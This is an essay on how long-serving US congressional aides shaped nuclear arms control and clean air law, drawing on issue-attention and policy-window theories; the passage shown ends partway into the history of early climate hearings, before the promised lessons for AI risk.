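# Long-Serving Congressional Staff in Arms Control and Climate Policy, and What Their Record Suggests for AI Risk

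## What committee staff do and how attention to a danger rises and falls

Members and committees of the US Congress employ staff to research, draft and negotiate legislation. Most stay for a few years and cover several subjects. A small number have spent decades on a single danger, mainly nuclear weapons or climate change, including long periods when voters and reporters gave it little attention. AI risk staff, whose work includes severe dangers from advanced artificial intelligence, now hold the same kinds of job.

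On 19 November 1991 a group of experts briefed Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, on what might happen to thousands of nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke apart. Afterwards three Senate aides, Robert Bell, Richard Combs and Kenneth Myers, stayed behind with one of the experts, the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter, and started drafting a law under which the United States would help pay to secure and destroy those weapons. None of the four could introduce a bill or vote on one. Congress passed the law, known as Nunn-Lugar, within weeks.

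### Who works for whom

Members of Congress hire and dismiss the staff of their own personal offices, and there is no standard job description. To learn what members expect of their aides, analysts at the Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress's in-house research agency, read job advertisements. An earlier CRS guide, *Congressional Staff*, notes that a member's own goals and the needs of constituents may determine how an office uses its staff. A danger that no constituent writes in about is therefore less likely to get their attention.

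Personal offices are also small. The House caps each at 18 permanent employees. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen 2023) found an average of 15, of whom only about eight worked in Washington. Those eight include the people who answer the phone and manage the schedule. The few who handle legislation divide every subject before Congress among themselves, so a personal aide may cover nuclear weapons, veterans' hospitals and farm subsidies in the same week.

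Committee staff can specialise because a committee has a defined field. Each party has its own staff on the committee. The chair comes from the majority party, and the minority's senior member is called the ranking member. According to the Congressional Institute's *Positions in Congressional Committee Offices* (2007), the staff director manages the committee and is the chair's top policy and political adviser, while the minority staff director does the same for the ranking member. Below them work lawyers, called counsel, and subject specialists, usually called professional staff members. Minority aides have less power, but in the Senate a federal statute, published by GovInfo, entitles them to equitable treatment in pay, office space and access to committee records.

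The specialists' share of the workforce has shrunk. Petersen counted 2,233 House committee staff in 1992 and 1,947 in 1994. In 1995, after Republicans won the House and cut committee budgets, there were 1,258. By 2023 there were 1,170, about one in eight House employees. The number of personal staff barely changed over the same decades. These counts come from House telephone directories, which Petersen warns are an imperfect record. Petersen suggests that the change may reflect a move away from shared work, such as legislation and investigation, towards constituent service and politics.

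A committee aide works for the chair or the ranking member, so the aide can lose the job when that person retires, loses an election or moves to another committee, or when the party loses its majority. Petersen and Eckman (2016), in *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in House Committees, 2006-2016*, used pay records to measure how long people had held their posts each March. Tenures were short just after the House changed hands. In March 2006 the median committee counsel had 1.8 years in post. In March 2007, after Democrats took the House, the median was 0.3. In March 2011, after Republicans took it back, all 15 people with the title of minority professional staff member had been in the job for less than a year. Some of them had surely just moved from majority to minority posts, and the count restarts whenever a job title changes, so the figures exaggerate how many people left.

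Long service is unusual among committee staff. Professional staff members had a median of two years in post over the decade, and 17.9% had five years or more. Between 2012 and 2016, an average of 3.9% had ten years or more. The records begin in October 2000 and follow job titles, so whole careers run longer than these figures show. But to spend twenty years on one subject, a staff member needs either an employer who keeps winning elections or a reputation good enough that the next chair, possibly from the other party, is willing to take them on.

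### One bill, from hearing to oversight

Suppose a Senate committee aide learns that foreign stores of weapons-grade uranium have poor locks and unpaid guards, and thinks the United States should pay for better security.

The work often starts with a hearing, which only the chair can decide to hold. If the chair agrees, staff choose the witnesses, talk to them beforehand, and write a background memo and most of the senators' questions. A competent aide knows roughly what each witness will say before the hearing begins. The hearing is meant to put the facts on the record and show other senators that the subject is respectable.

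Next, the aide outlines the bill, and lawyers in the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel, who serve both parties, turn the outline into statutory language. The aide calls colleagues in other offices to look for supporters. Only a senator can introduce the bill, and that senator becomes its sponsor. From then on, the aide negotiates in the sponsor's name, with as much authority as the sponsor gives, and cannot move the bill forward if the sponsor loses interest.

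Markup is the meeting at which the committee goes through the text, votes on amendments and decides whether to send the bill to the full Senate. By then, majority and minority aides have usually spent weeks negotiating the wording, and they leave to the senators whatever they could not settle. Only senators may offer amendments or vote. Afterwards the staff write the committee report, which explains what each clause is for. Officials and some judges consult it for years.

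On the Senate floor, aides may sit beside a senator and whisper, but they may not join the debate. They write speeches, count votes and answer other offices' objections. In the Senate a contested bill generally needs 60 votes to end debate, so a small programme is unlikely to get its own vote. Much of an aide's skill is in finding a larger bill that has to pass, such as the yearly defence authorisation, and persuading its managers to add the programme to it. In the House the majority leadership controls the schedule, and the Rules Committee sets the terms of debate.

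Both chambers must pass the same text of a bill. When their versions differ, a conference committee of senators and representatives may settle the differences, though in recent decades party leaders have often done this informally. Either way, aides compare the two texts and resolve most of the differences themselves, while members make the big decisions and sign the result.

The longest stage, which few reporters follow, begins after the president signs the bill. A law that authorises a programme does not normally supply the money, which takes a separate appropriation, usually every year. Aides read the agency's reports, visit the sites, find out why equipment such as locks has not arrived, and write the correction into next year's bill. If the agency refuses to answer, only the committee or its chair can issue a subpoena.

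Only the Senate votes on treaties, and approval requires a two-thirds majority. Aides draft the resolution of ratification, the text in which the Senate gives its consent and sets its conditions.

### Downs's cycle and Kingdon's windows

Two years after the first Earth Day, the economist Anthony Downs asked in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) how long Americans would go on caring about pollution. He thought public attention to most domestic problems goes through a cycle of five stages in the same order.

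In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed it. Downs observed that conditions are usually worse at this point than they are later, when everyone is upset. A dramatic event then starts the second stage, alarmed discovery, which comes with a euphoric belief that the country can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise how much they would have to give up to fix it, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Cars cause smog, for example, but people like having them. In the fourth stage, some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and suppress it, and others get bored, while a newer problem enters its own second stage. In the final, post-problem stage, the issue moves into "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest."

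That last stage differs from the first because the burst of attention has usually left behind institutions and programmes, which Downs said "almost always persist." The problem can also regain attention if it becomes linked to a later public concern. Downs's example of persistence was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the War on Poverty. But Congress replaced the office with another agency within three years of his writing and abolished the successor in 1981, although several of the programmes it started, including Head Start, survived elsewhere. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea against the history of federal agencies. It found that reorganisation peaks during public concern or just after it, which supports Downs. It also found that governments tend to replace agencies rather than leave them idle, which suggests that the institutions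 and programmes left by a peak still need defenders.

Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and are no longer exciting. Climate change matches the second condition almost perfectly, since nearly everyone burns fuel. Nuclear war fits badly because it is not a domestic problem and hurts hardly anyone until it happens. Attention to it has followed confrontations between governments more than public recognition of the costs.

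Downs explained why attention fades, while the political scientist John Kingdon asked why only some proposals become law when attention arrives. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials, aides and lobbyists in health and transport policy over four years. His model, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) restates, has three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, the strongest of which are thoroughly worked out and easy to implement. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and the national mood. A policy window opens when a crisis or a new government lets somebody join the three streams. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in a survey of research that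 builds on the book, say these windows are often brief.

Kingdon placed congressional aides in a "hidden cluster" with academics and career officials. This group largely determines which solutions are considered, while a "visible cluster" of presidents, members of Congress and the press largely determines which subjects get attention. In a process Kingdon called softening up, people in the hidden cluster circulate drafts, hold hearings that lead to no action, and get colleagues used to an idea years before it has a chance of passing. They need to start early because a proposal takes far longer to prepare than the opportunity to pass it lasts, so someone who begins drafting on the day of a crisis will generally be too late.

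One difficulty with this account is that people mostly recognise a window after a law has passed through it. Unused windows leave little trace, and an aide waiting for one cannot tell whether it will come. Still, the two theories together imply two jobs for an aide in an attention trough, a period when the danger persists but the press and public have lost interest. These are to have legislative text ready and to protect whatever the last peak in attention created.

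### When Americans paid attention

Pollsters measure attention either by asking people to name the country's most important problem without prompting, or by naming a problem and asking how much people worry about it. The two measures can diverge. In Gallup's polling, the share of Americans who picked air and water pollution as one of three problems deserving government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Later in the decade, Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* reported that pollution had largely disappeared from unprompted lists of the biggest problems, yet support for environmental protection had held up. A later review, Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment*, found that almost everyone was committed to a clean environment, but most people had no idea what was in the toxic-waste bill then before Congress. It argued that voters who agree on the goal tend to leave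 the means to their representatives. In practice, representatives leave much of that work to staff.

The early figures on nuclear war come from the historian Paul Boyer, who in 1984 traced how the subject dropped out of American life after 1963. They are rough because polls at the time did not always separate nuclear war from war in general. Votes and audience sizes give a better idea of the scale of public attention in the early 1980s. The climate figures come mostly from Gallup and show the share of Americans who say they worry "a great deal" about global warming or the greenhouse effect. The 2022 figure on Russia is from the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation.

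| Danger | Period | Attention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1959 | Peak | 64% call it the most urgent national problem |
| | 1964 to late 1970s | Trough | 16% in 1964, after which it drops out of the surveys |
| | 1982–83 | Peak | Voters in eight of nine states back a weapons freeze in November 1982; about 100 million people watch the television film *The Day After* a year later |
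| | 1992 to 2021 | Trough | Crime, health care and the deficit lead Gallup's lists in the mid-1990s; fear of war scarcely registers |
| | 2022 | Brief revival | Close to half are very concerned that Russia will target the US with nuclear weapons |
| Climate change | 1988–91 | First peak | Share who have heard of the greenhouse effect rises from 39% in 1986 to 58% in 1988; 35% worry a great deal in 1989 |
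| | 1997 | Trough | 24% |
| | 2000 | Peak | 40% |
| | 2004 | Trough | 26% |
| | 2007 | Peak | 41% |
| | 2011 | Trough | 25% |
| | 2017 to 2023 | High plateau | 45% in 2017, then around four in ten |

Attention to nuclear danger stayed low for a long period, with one large interruption of the kind Downs described. After the attacks of September 2001, the theft of nuclear material drew attention as a terrorist threat.

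Major legislation has not always coincided with these peaks in public concern. The Senate aides drafted Nunn-Lugar in 1991, when public fear of nuclear war was falling. In June 2009, the House passed its only economy-wide cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let polluters trade permits. Gallup's measure of worry had been falling for two years by then. The agencies in Peters and Hogwood's study did cluster around peaks of concern, so public attention clearly has some effect. But a coup in Moscow or a change of president can create a chance to legislate even while concern is falling, and an aide who watched only the polls would have missed both chances.

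## Arms control specialists in the Senate, 1946 to 1990

For thirty years Congress kept most of its nuclear expertise in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up with nine members from each chamber. The act required the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made bombs and developed reactors, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." Unlike other joint committees, which normally only study issues, the Joint Committee could send bills to the floor of both chambers. Its staff read secrets that most members of Congress never saw.

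The staff did not support arms control at first. William Borden, the lawyer who directed the staff from 1949 to 1953, expected a surprise nuclear attack and helped the chairman, Brien McMahon, press President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. A few months after leaving the job, Borden wrote to the FBI that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had advised against that bomb, was probably a Soviet agent. The letter set off the inquiry that led to Oppenheimer losing his security clearance.

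By the 1970s the committee was better known as a promoter of civilian nuclear power, and other members had come to resent its hold on the subject. Leonard Weiss, an aide who arrived in 1976, complains in the Senate Historical Office's *Leonard Weiss Oral History Interviews* that when a nuclear bill needed a conference, the committee held it with itself. Three General Electric engineers resigned over reactor safety that year, and Weiss thought the committee's rough treatment of them at a public hearing was the last straw. He was not a neutral observer, since he had disliked the committee's politics too much to apply for a job there, but Congress did abolish the committee in 1977.

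Several Senate committees now needed specialists. Foreign Relations dealt with treaties and Armed Services with weapons. The Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, judged whether the United States could detect cheating on treaties. Edward Levine, later a leading treaty aide, started his Senate career there. Governmental Affairs, a committee mostly concerned with how agencies are run, took up the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries because no other committee was working on it. Committee staff did not always work for the committee as a whole. *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler, 2001) lists John Holum as Foreign Relations staff from 1965 to 1979, but Holum described the job as working for one senator, George McGovern.

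### Leonard Weiss and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act

Weiss, a University of Maryland professor who worked on differential equations, came to the Senate in January 1976 on a one-year fellowship from an engineers' society. Friends on the left advised against working for a senator who already agreed with them. Weiss chose John Glenn, a former astronaut and centrist Ohio Democrat who seemed open to persuasion. In 1977 Glenn became chairman of a new subcommittee on energy and nuclear proliferation and made Weiss its staff director. Weiss held that post until 1980 and the minority equivalent from 1981 to 1986. Weiss then directed the full committee's staff from 1987 to 1994 and its minority staff from 1995 until Glenn retired in 1999.

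They took up the problem that civilian nuclear programmes could supply material for bombs. This had become obvious to specialists in 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a supposedly civilian programme. Reactors produce plutonium as they burn uranium. Reprocessing separates it chemically from the spent fuel, and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb. The United States was selling reactors and fuel abroad, yet no statute set detailed criteria for who could buy them.

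The 1978 Act set those criteria. A country without nuclear weapons that wants American reactors or fuel must accept safeguards (international inspection and accounting) on all its nuclear facilities, including those it built itself or bought elsewhere. It must protect the material against theft. It may not reprocess the spent fuel without American consent. If it explodes a nuclear device, American nuclear exports to it stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor licensing, applies the criteria to each export licence. The president can overrule a refusal, and under the Act as passed, Congress could then overrule the president.

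The Act had more than one author. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Leonard Weiss* calls Weiss its chief architect, while SourceWatch's *Paul Leventhal* credits Leventhal, the committee's special counsel from 1972 to 1976, with the investigations and legislation behind it. Both claims can be true. A letter in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nuclear Policy Statement Meeting* (1976) shows that the committee had already negotiated a compromise with the Ford administration on an earlier export bill. That bill did not pass. Weiss and Connie Evans, an aide to the committee's senior Republican, Charles Percy, replaced it with a new one, which was ready at the beginning of 1977.

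Hearings began that April. Weiss spent the summer negotiating the text with the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the energy department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and by the autumn the Carter administration could accept it. Agreement with the Foreign Relations Committee was harder to reach, because two of its aides wanted the world to run reactors on plutonium. Weiss and one of them, Ira Nordlicht, worked until five in the morning on a single section of the Senate report. They never agreed on the wording, so they quoted senators on both sides instead.

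James McClure, an Idaho Republican who strongly favoured nuclear power, had a long list of amendments. Weiss spent three weeks going through them with McClure's aide, accepting some, rewriting others and refusing the few that would have gutted the bill. McClure still let the bill go to the floor, expecting to raise the rejected amendments again in conference. On 7 February 1978, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, Glenn defeated by 56 votes to 36 an amendment that would have let the regulators review some export licences only once every five years. The bill then passed 88 to 3, though the earlier vote showed that a sizable minority of the Senate would have accepted a weaker one.

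Weiss and Evans avoided a conference committee through a plan they had made with aides to the House sponsors. They would take a milder bill that the House had already passed, replace all of its text with the Senate's, and send it back. Each chamber then had to agree without objection. When the leading House opponent asked whether the returned bill was much like the original, a sponsor said it was, "even though it wasn't," as Weiss put it. McClure sent Weiss a note of congratulations.

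The first serious test came in 1980, when India wanted fuel for its reactors at Tarapur but still refused inspections of all its facilities. The regulators voted 5 to 0 against the shipment. President Carter overruled them, and the House voted to block the shipment. Glenn led the same effort in the Senate and lost 46 to 48, as the League of Conservation Voters' *1980 Scorecard Vote* (1980) records. The Act required the administration only to try to renegotiate its agreement with Euratom, Europe's nuclear agency, and Euratom declined. Congress never properly funded a section that Weiss wrote on non-nuclear energy for poor countries. Other exporters resisted the inspection rule for years but eventually adopted it after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which by Weiss's count took 13 years.

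Because Weiss served for so long, he could keep arguing about what the Act meant. One clause concerned "timely warning", the idea that if a country diverted plutonium, Washington should find out early enough to act before that country had a bomb. In 1995, when probably few people in the Senate remembered the drafting, Glenn complained that successive administrations had emptied the phrase of meaning, and he put Weiss's interpretation into the Congressional Record, published by GovInfo.

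Weiss's independence had limits. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a flash over the South Atlantic, and Weiss, like many analysts, believed it was a nuclear test, probably Israeli. When CBS came to film an interview, the White House telephoned Glenn, who forbade Weiss to say so. Not wanting to lose the job, Weiss gave an evasive answer on camera. In the 1990s Weiss tried to become a nuclear regulatory commissioner, but the industry's hostility over the Act ended the candidacy.

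### Fosdick, Perle and the Jackson amendment

Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, had built an equally knowledgeable staff with a much lower opinion of arms agreements. Dorothy Fosdick came from the State Department's policy planning staff and advised Jackson for "nearly three decades" (LittleSis), from the mid-1950s until he died in September 1983. Richard Perle, a generation younger, worked for Jackson from 1969 to 1980.

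In May 1972 President Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. One was a treaty restricting defences against ballistic missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years at roughly existing levels. That left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines, against 1,054 and 710 for the United States. The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both.

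Jackson's staff thought launchers were the wrong thing for the agreement to count. A former aide, almost certainly Perle, told the broadcaster WGBH about a secret memorandum that Jackson sent in October 1970 to Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser. In it, Jackson warned that Moscow could triple its effective force without adding a launcher, by putting better missiles with several warheads into the same silos. In the interview, *Senator Jackson's Understanding of the SALT I Treaty*, the aide says that this is exactly what happened. Soviet missiles did improve much as Jackson predicted, but the aide does not mention that Washington was putting multiple warheads on its own missiles faster.

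The staff used hearings to give Jackson official records he could quote, and one witness supplied two of them on 25 July 1972. William Van Cleave, a professor who had advised the American delegation and come away scornful of it, testified that morning to the Armed Services Committee. The published testimony, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (1972), lists just two senators present, the chairman and Jackson, with Perle among the staff. The same day Van Cleave testified behind closed doors to a subcommittee that Jackson chaired and whose staff Fosdick directed. He said the Americans had bargained mainly with one another and had shown so much eagerness for a deal that Moscow could wait for concessions. The Defense Department cleared the transcript, and the Senate Committee on Government Operations published it in *International Negotiation*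 (1973) with the morning's testimony as an appendix.

Nine days later Jackson proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union." The request had no legal force, but it was very hard to vote against. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) that Jackson designed it this way. Jackson knew that the agreement would pass and wanted a standard by which to judge the next one.

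The standard was loose. In the debate Jackson first asked for equal numbers of land and sea missiles. A week later the measure was launchers adjusted for throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, in which the Soviet Union had a large advantage. By September it included bombers. The amendment passed 56 to 35 on 14 September 1972, and the Senate approved the amended resolution 88 to 2 the same day. The House accepted it 308 to 4.

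In early August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, protested to Kissinger about the amendment and asked how Washington would feel if the Soviets attached reservations of their own. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Kissinger's reply that the administration was neutral. The New York Times was reporting at the time that the White House apparently supported Jackson.

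In November 1974 President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings for the next treaty. Each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. After the 1972 vote no president could easily have won the Senate's consent to unequal numbers, though no document proves that the amendment led to the equal ceilings. The amendment also kept negotiators from trading a Soviet lead in one kind of weapon for an American lead in another, and Kissinger complained about that. The former aide answered that Kissinger had negotiated SALT I without any such rule and had come home with a lopsided deal.

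Equal ceilings did not satisfy Jackson either. In February 1977 he sent President Carter a memorandum of more than twenty pages, written largely by Perle, arguing for much deeper limits on Soviet missiles. Carter already wanted lower limits and proposed them in March. Brezhnev refused to discard the Vladivostok terms, and SALT II, which Carter signed in June 1979, stayed close to them. The treaty set equal limits on launchers, but it let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles of a kind the United States did not have, so the two sides remained unequal in throw-weight.

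Two sets of Senate specialists then examined the same treaty and helped their committees reach opposite results. Foreign Relations approved it in November, 9 to 6. In December ten members of Armed Services endorsed a report that found it contrary to American security, and the other seven declined to vote either way. Days later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and it never came to a floor vote. The invasion ended the treaty's chance of approval, but Jackson's side had already made a two-thirds vote look doubtful. They could do that because Perle knew the treaty's details at least as well as the officials defending it. In 1981 Perle became an assistant secretary of defense in the Reagan administration.

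### The freeze and the work of the 1980s

The Republicans won the Senate in the 1980 election, which put Weiss in the minority. The subcommittee's Democratic staff shrank, and Weiss moved to an office in a former apartment house with floors too weak for a four-drawer filing cabinet. The minority could not hold its own hearings, but it could still write to agencies and ask the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, to investigate. Weiss made many such requests under Glenn's signature about security breaches at the weapons laboratories, and sometimes asked for a particular investigator by name. Weiss also wrote speeches for Glenn about Pakistan's bomb programme, which was accelerating and which the administration preferred not to discuss.

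A good memory was useful in classified briefings. When officials briefed Glenn on other countries' nuclear work, they sometimes asked Weiss to leave as the material became more secret. Weiss usually knew roughly what was coming, and would tell Glenn what to bear in mind before leaving.

Staff on both sides also used reporting requirements, which make an agency explain its reasoning to Congress in writing. In December 1982 the Senate voted 56 to 42 for another Jackson amendment, which required the secretary of defense to produce a full comparison of programmes to modernise strategic weapons. Such a report doesn't change policy by itself, but it gives aides figures that the department cannot later disown, and the department must deliver it even if the press has no interest in the subject.

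Then the public did become interested. The nuclear freeze movement, whose supporters had won most of the 1982 state votes on a freeze, wanted both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Christopher Paine, its legislative strategist, took part in the House debate that ended with a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983. The Senate rejected its own version that October, 58 to 40. Jackson and the Virginia Republican John Warner had already offered senators an alternative that reused the 1972 formula, a freeze at equal and sharply reduced levels. Senators could support it and tell voters they were for a freeze, while leaving Reagan free to build new missiles first.

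The freeze movement did supply people, and a House majority willing to vote for limits. Paine became an aide to Representative Edward Markey in 1984 and chose a part of the freeze that could be written as law, an end to nuclear tests. As he explains in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, the bill cut off money for American tests above one kiloton, a small fraction of the usual size, but only if the Soviet Union observed the same limit, so opponents could not call it unilateral disarmament. The standard objection was that nobody could verify Soviet compliance. In the summer of 1986, American scientists working privately with the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Paine put a display about the project in the lobby that members crossed on their way to vote, and the House passed the measure that August. During a break in a hearing,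 Perle demanded to know whether American scientists were really working in the Soviet Union without his knowledge, and Paine confirmed that they were.

After the Democrats won back the Senate, Paine moved there to work for Edward Kennedy. He tried for two years to pass the same limit and failed. Test-ban advocates instead got a compromise with the administration for talks in stages, and a programme that made the energy department study how to maintain its weapons without exploding them. By then the mass protests of 1982 had ended. The freeze campaign had shown representatives that voters cared, but it had never won enough Senate votes for a binding limit, let alone a treaty.

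Senate specialists also defended the 1972 missile defence treaty, which Jackson had supported. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of it, championed by Perle, that would allow the United States to test space-based defences. Sam Nunn and Robert Bell, an Armed Services aide, went through the classified negotiating record, and in March 1987 Nunn reported to the Senate that it did not support the new reading. That September the Senate voted to hold Reagan to the old one. Two weeks later, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987), it voted 55 to 44 against setting aside a proposal to bind the president by law to key limits of SALT II, a treaty the Senate had never approved.

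Party leaders had meanwhile tried to prevent such disputes. Three arms treaties signed in the 1970s were still waiting for approval, partly because senators had not looked hard at the terms until after the president signed them. In January 1985 the Senate's two party leaders, Robert Dole and Robert Byrd, set up the Senate Arms Control Observer Group. Its members, from both parties, travelled to Geneva, where new talks with the Soviet Union opened that March. They did not negotiate, but American negotiators briefed them in confidence and heard their objections while the text could still change. Staff with security clearances also attended briefings, so aides on several committees could follow a draft for years before it reached their committees.

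The first treaty to come out of the Geneva talks banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5 in May 1988. Weeks before the vote, the committees found a problem the Observer Group had not caught, which was that the American and Soviet governments disagreed about what inspectors were entitled to see. Senate leaders delayed the debate until the two governments had settled the point in writing.

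Weiss fared worse that spring, when a new nuclear agreement with Japan came before the Senate. It gave Japan advance consent to reprocess American fuel, and Glenn opposed it. Weiss expected several days to prepare, then learned one morning that the debate would begin within the hour. Dan Evans, a Republican from Washington state, read a long and technically excellent speech in favour while Weiss sat on the Senate floor writing Glenn's reply by hand. Weiss later found out that a nuclear industry lobbyist, who was a former nuclear regulatory commissioner, had written Evans's speech. Glenn's side lost by about 52 to 30.

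The test-ban talks that Paine had helped to force began with a treaty Nixon had signed in 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Senate had never approved it because of doubts about verification. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its explosions. Paine regarded the exercise as a way for the two weapons establishments to put off a real ban, but it led to new inspection terms, and in September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0.

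## From the Clean Air Act to tradable pollution permits, 1963 to 1990

When Congress began working on air pollution, it had hardly any specialists of its own. In 1963 the Senate Public Works Committee, which mainly handled roads and dams, set up a subcommittee on air and water pollution under Edmund Muskie, a Maine Democrat. Muskie at first relied on personal staff and officials borrowed from the Public Health Service. Leon Billings, a Democrat, became the subcommittee's first full-time aide in 1966 and worked on clean air law there until 1978. Tom Jorling arrived in 1968 as the committee's counsel for the Republicans and stayed four years.

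Jorling called himself a progressive, as Guillén reports in *Q&A* (2026), but the Kentucky Republican John Sherman Cooper recruited him for the job anyway. He had a law degree and postgraduate training in ecology, which almost nobody in Washington had. Billings described himself as "the political guy" and admitted that he knew nothing about the environment.

The two drove to work together in Billings's truck, taking detours around riots, and discussed the committee's business on the way. In *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, Daniels, Follett and Davis credit these drives with maintaining trust between the two parties' staffs. The committee also met behind closed doors, as Senate committees generally did before 1973, so senators could argue and change their minds without an audience. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Leon Billings & Tom Jorling* (2015), Billings thought it was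 important that senators could meet this way, did not yet have to raise campaign money constantly, and had time to read.

The two aides also had public opinion behind them. The first Earth Day took place in April 1970, and President Nixon and Muskie, who hoped to run against him, were competing for credit on the issue. Some kind of clean air law was going to pass, and the staff had the chance to decide how hard it would be to ignore.

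### How Billings and Jorling wrote the 1970 Act

Earlier federal laws had mostly paid for research and encouraged the states to act. The 1970 Clean Air Act required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common pollutants in the air, and the states to meet them by fixed dates. Carmakers had to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years.

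Jorling thought that "discretion always meant either delay or non-performance." So he and Billings changed "may" to "shall" where the text described an agency's duties. They also removed what they called weasel words, such as "significantly", which a reluctant official could use to argue that a duty did not apply. They proposed dropping the test of whether a standard was technologically and economically feasible. The senators agreed. Billings explained in *The Muskie Legacy* (2005) that officials at the time expected to choose which parts of a law to enforce, and when.

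That left the problem of what to do if the EPA disobeyed. Philip Hart of Michigan, Muskie's closest friend in the Senate, wanted to allow class actions in which judges would decide how much pollution was acceptable. Muskie would not let courts set standards. According to Billings, Jorling then suggested a narrower provision that would let any citizen sue an official who failed to perform a required duty, or a polluter if the government failed to act. Muskie told Hart he could take the credit, then warned the committee that Hart would offer the class-action version on the Senate floor unless it adopted this one. Daniels and colleagues trace the idea back to Joseph Sax, a Michigan law professor who had pressed it on Hart. Nearly every later federal environmental statute contains a similar clause.

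The car industry noticed that Billings was drafting the bill. Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, told him over dinner that no member of the committee had read it and that only Billings understood it. This was unfair to Muskie, who took three-inch briefing binders home at night. Muskie disliked his aide's fame. When the Washington Post listed Billings among the capital's powerful staff, Muskie spent the next two-hour committee meeting calling him "Power in Washington." Billings concluded that he had influence only because Muskie did, and that "there was never a Leon Billings amendment." In December 1976 Muskie recommended Billings to President-elect Carter as head of the EPA, but Carter chose somebody else.

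The Senate passed its bill unanimously in September 1970. The House had passed a weaker one, closer to what the Nixon administration wanted, and in conference House members tried to remove the car deadline and let regulators consider cost. Muskie refused, and Nixon signed the final bill on the last day of the year. The carmakers then missed the deadline, got several extensions, and met most of the original standards about six years late. Muskie had half expected this, and had agreed with Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican on the subcommittee, that Congress would move the dates if the technology was not ready in time.

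### A law for pollutants nobody had listed

The Act let the EPA add to the list of pollutants it regulated. It protected public "welfare" as well as health, and defined welfare to include effects on weather and climate. The provision on new vehicles, as amended in 1977, does not mention carbon dioxide, but it requires the EPA to set standards for "any air pollutant" that contributes to pollution which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health or welfare.

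Thirty years later, in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases fit the Act's definition of an air pollutant (Congressional Research Service, 2014). The Court added that if the EPA found these gases dangerous, it had to regulate them and could not refuse for policy reasons outside the statute. That duty came largely from the word "shall" in the clause. The EPA made the finding for six gases in 2009 (*Rescinding the Endangerment Finding*, 2026). But the clause also leaves the finding to the administrator's "judgment", so Billings and Jorling had left the agency some discretion, and in 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding.

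Whether anyone in 1970 had carbon dioxide in mind is disputed. The Court wrote that the study of climate change was then in its infancy. Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *The Supreme Court case that could limit the EPA's power*, found more than 100 congressional hearings in the 1960s that discussed carbon dioxide, the greenhouse effect or climate. Muskie's staff tracked press coverage of the subject, Grist reports, and on 21 September 1970 Muskie warned the Senate that unchecked pollution could "threaten irreversible atmospheric and climatic changes." But Rafe Pomerance, an environmental lobbyist who worked on clean air law for most of the 1970s, recalls in Rosenblum and Pomerance's *A Conversation* (2020) that he never heard anybody bring up global warming in those years.

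The drafters gave their own answer in a court brief supporting the EPA's limits on power plants. Billings and Jorling (2016) argue in *Brief of Leon G. Billings and Thomas C. Jorling as Amici Curiae* that Congress meant the Act to cover "all known and later discovered air pollutants," and that it therefore covers carbon dioxide. They were writing 46 years later, in support of one side in a lawsuit. But they needed to show only that the law was open-ended, and the text supports them on that. It is much less clear that the senators who voted for it expected anyone to use it to rebuild the electricity industry.

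### Aides and the first climate hearings of the 1980s

Whatever Muskie knew about climate change in 1970, Congress still did not consider it regularly in 1980. Three aides, each working for a different member, helped to make it a regular subject there.

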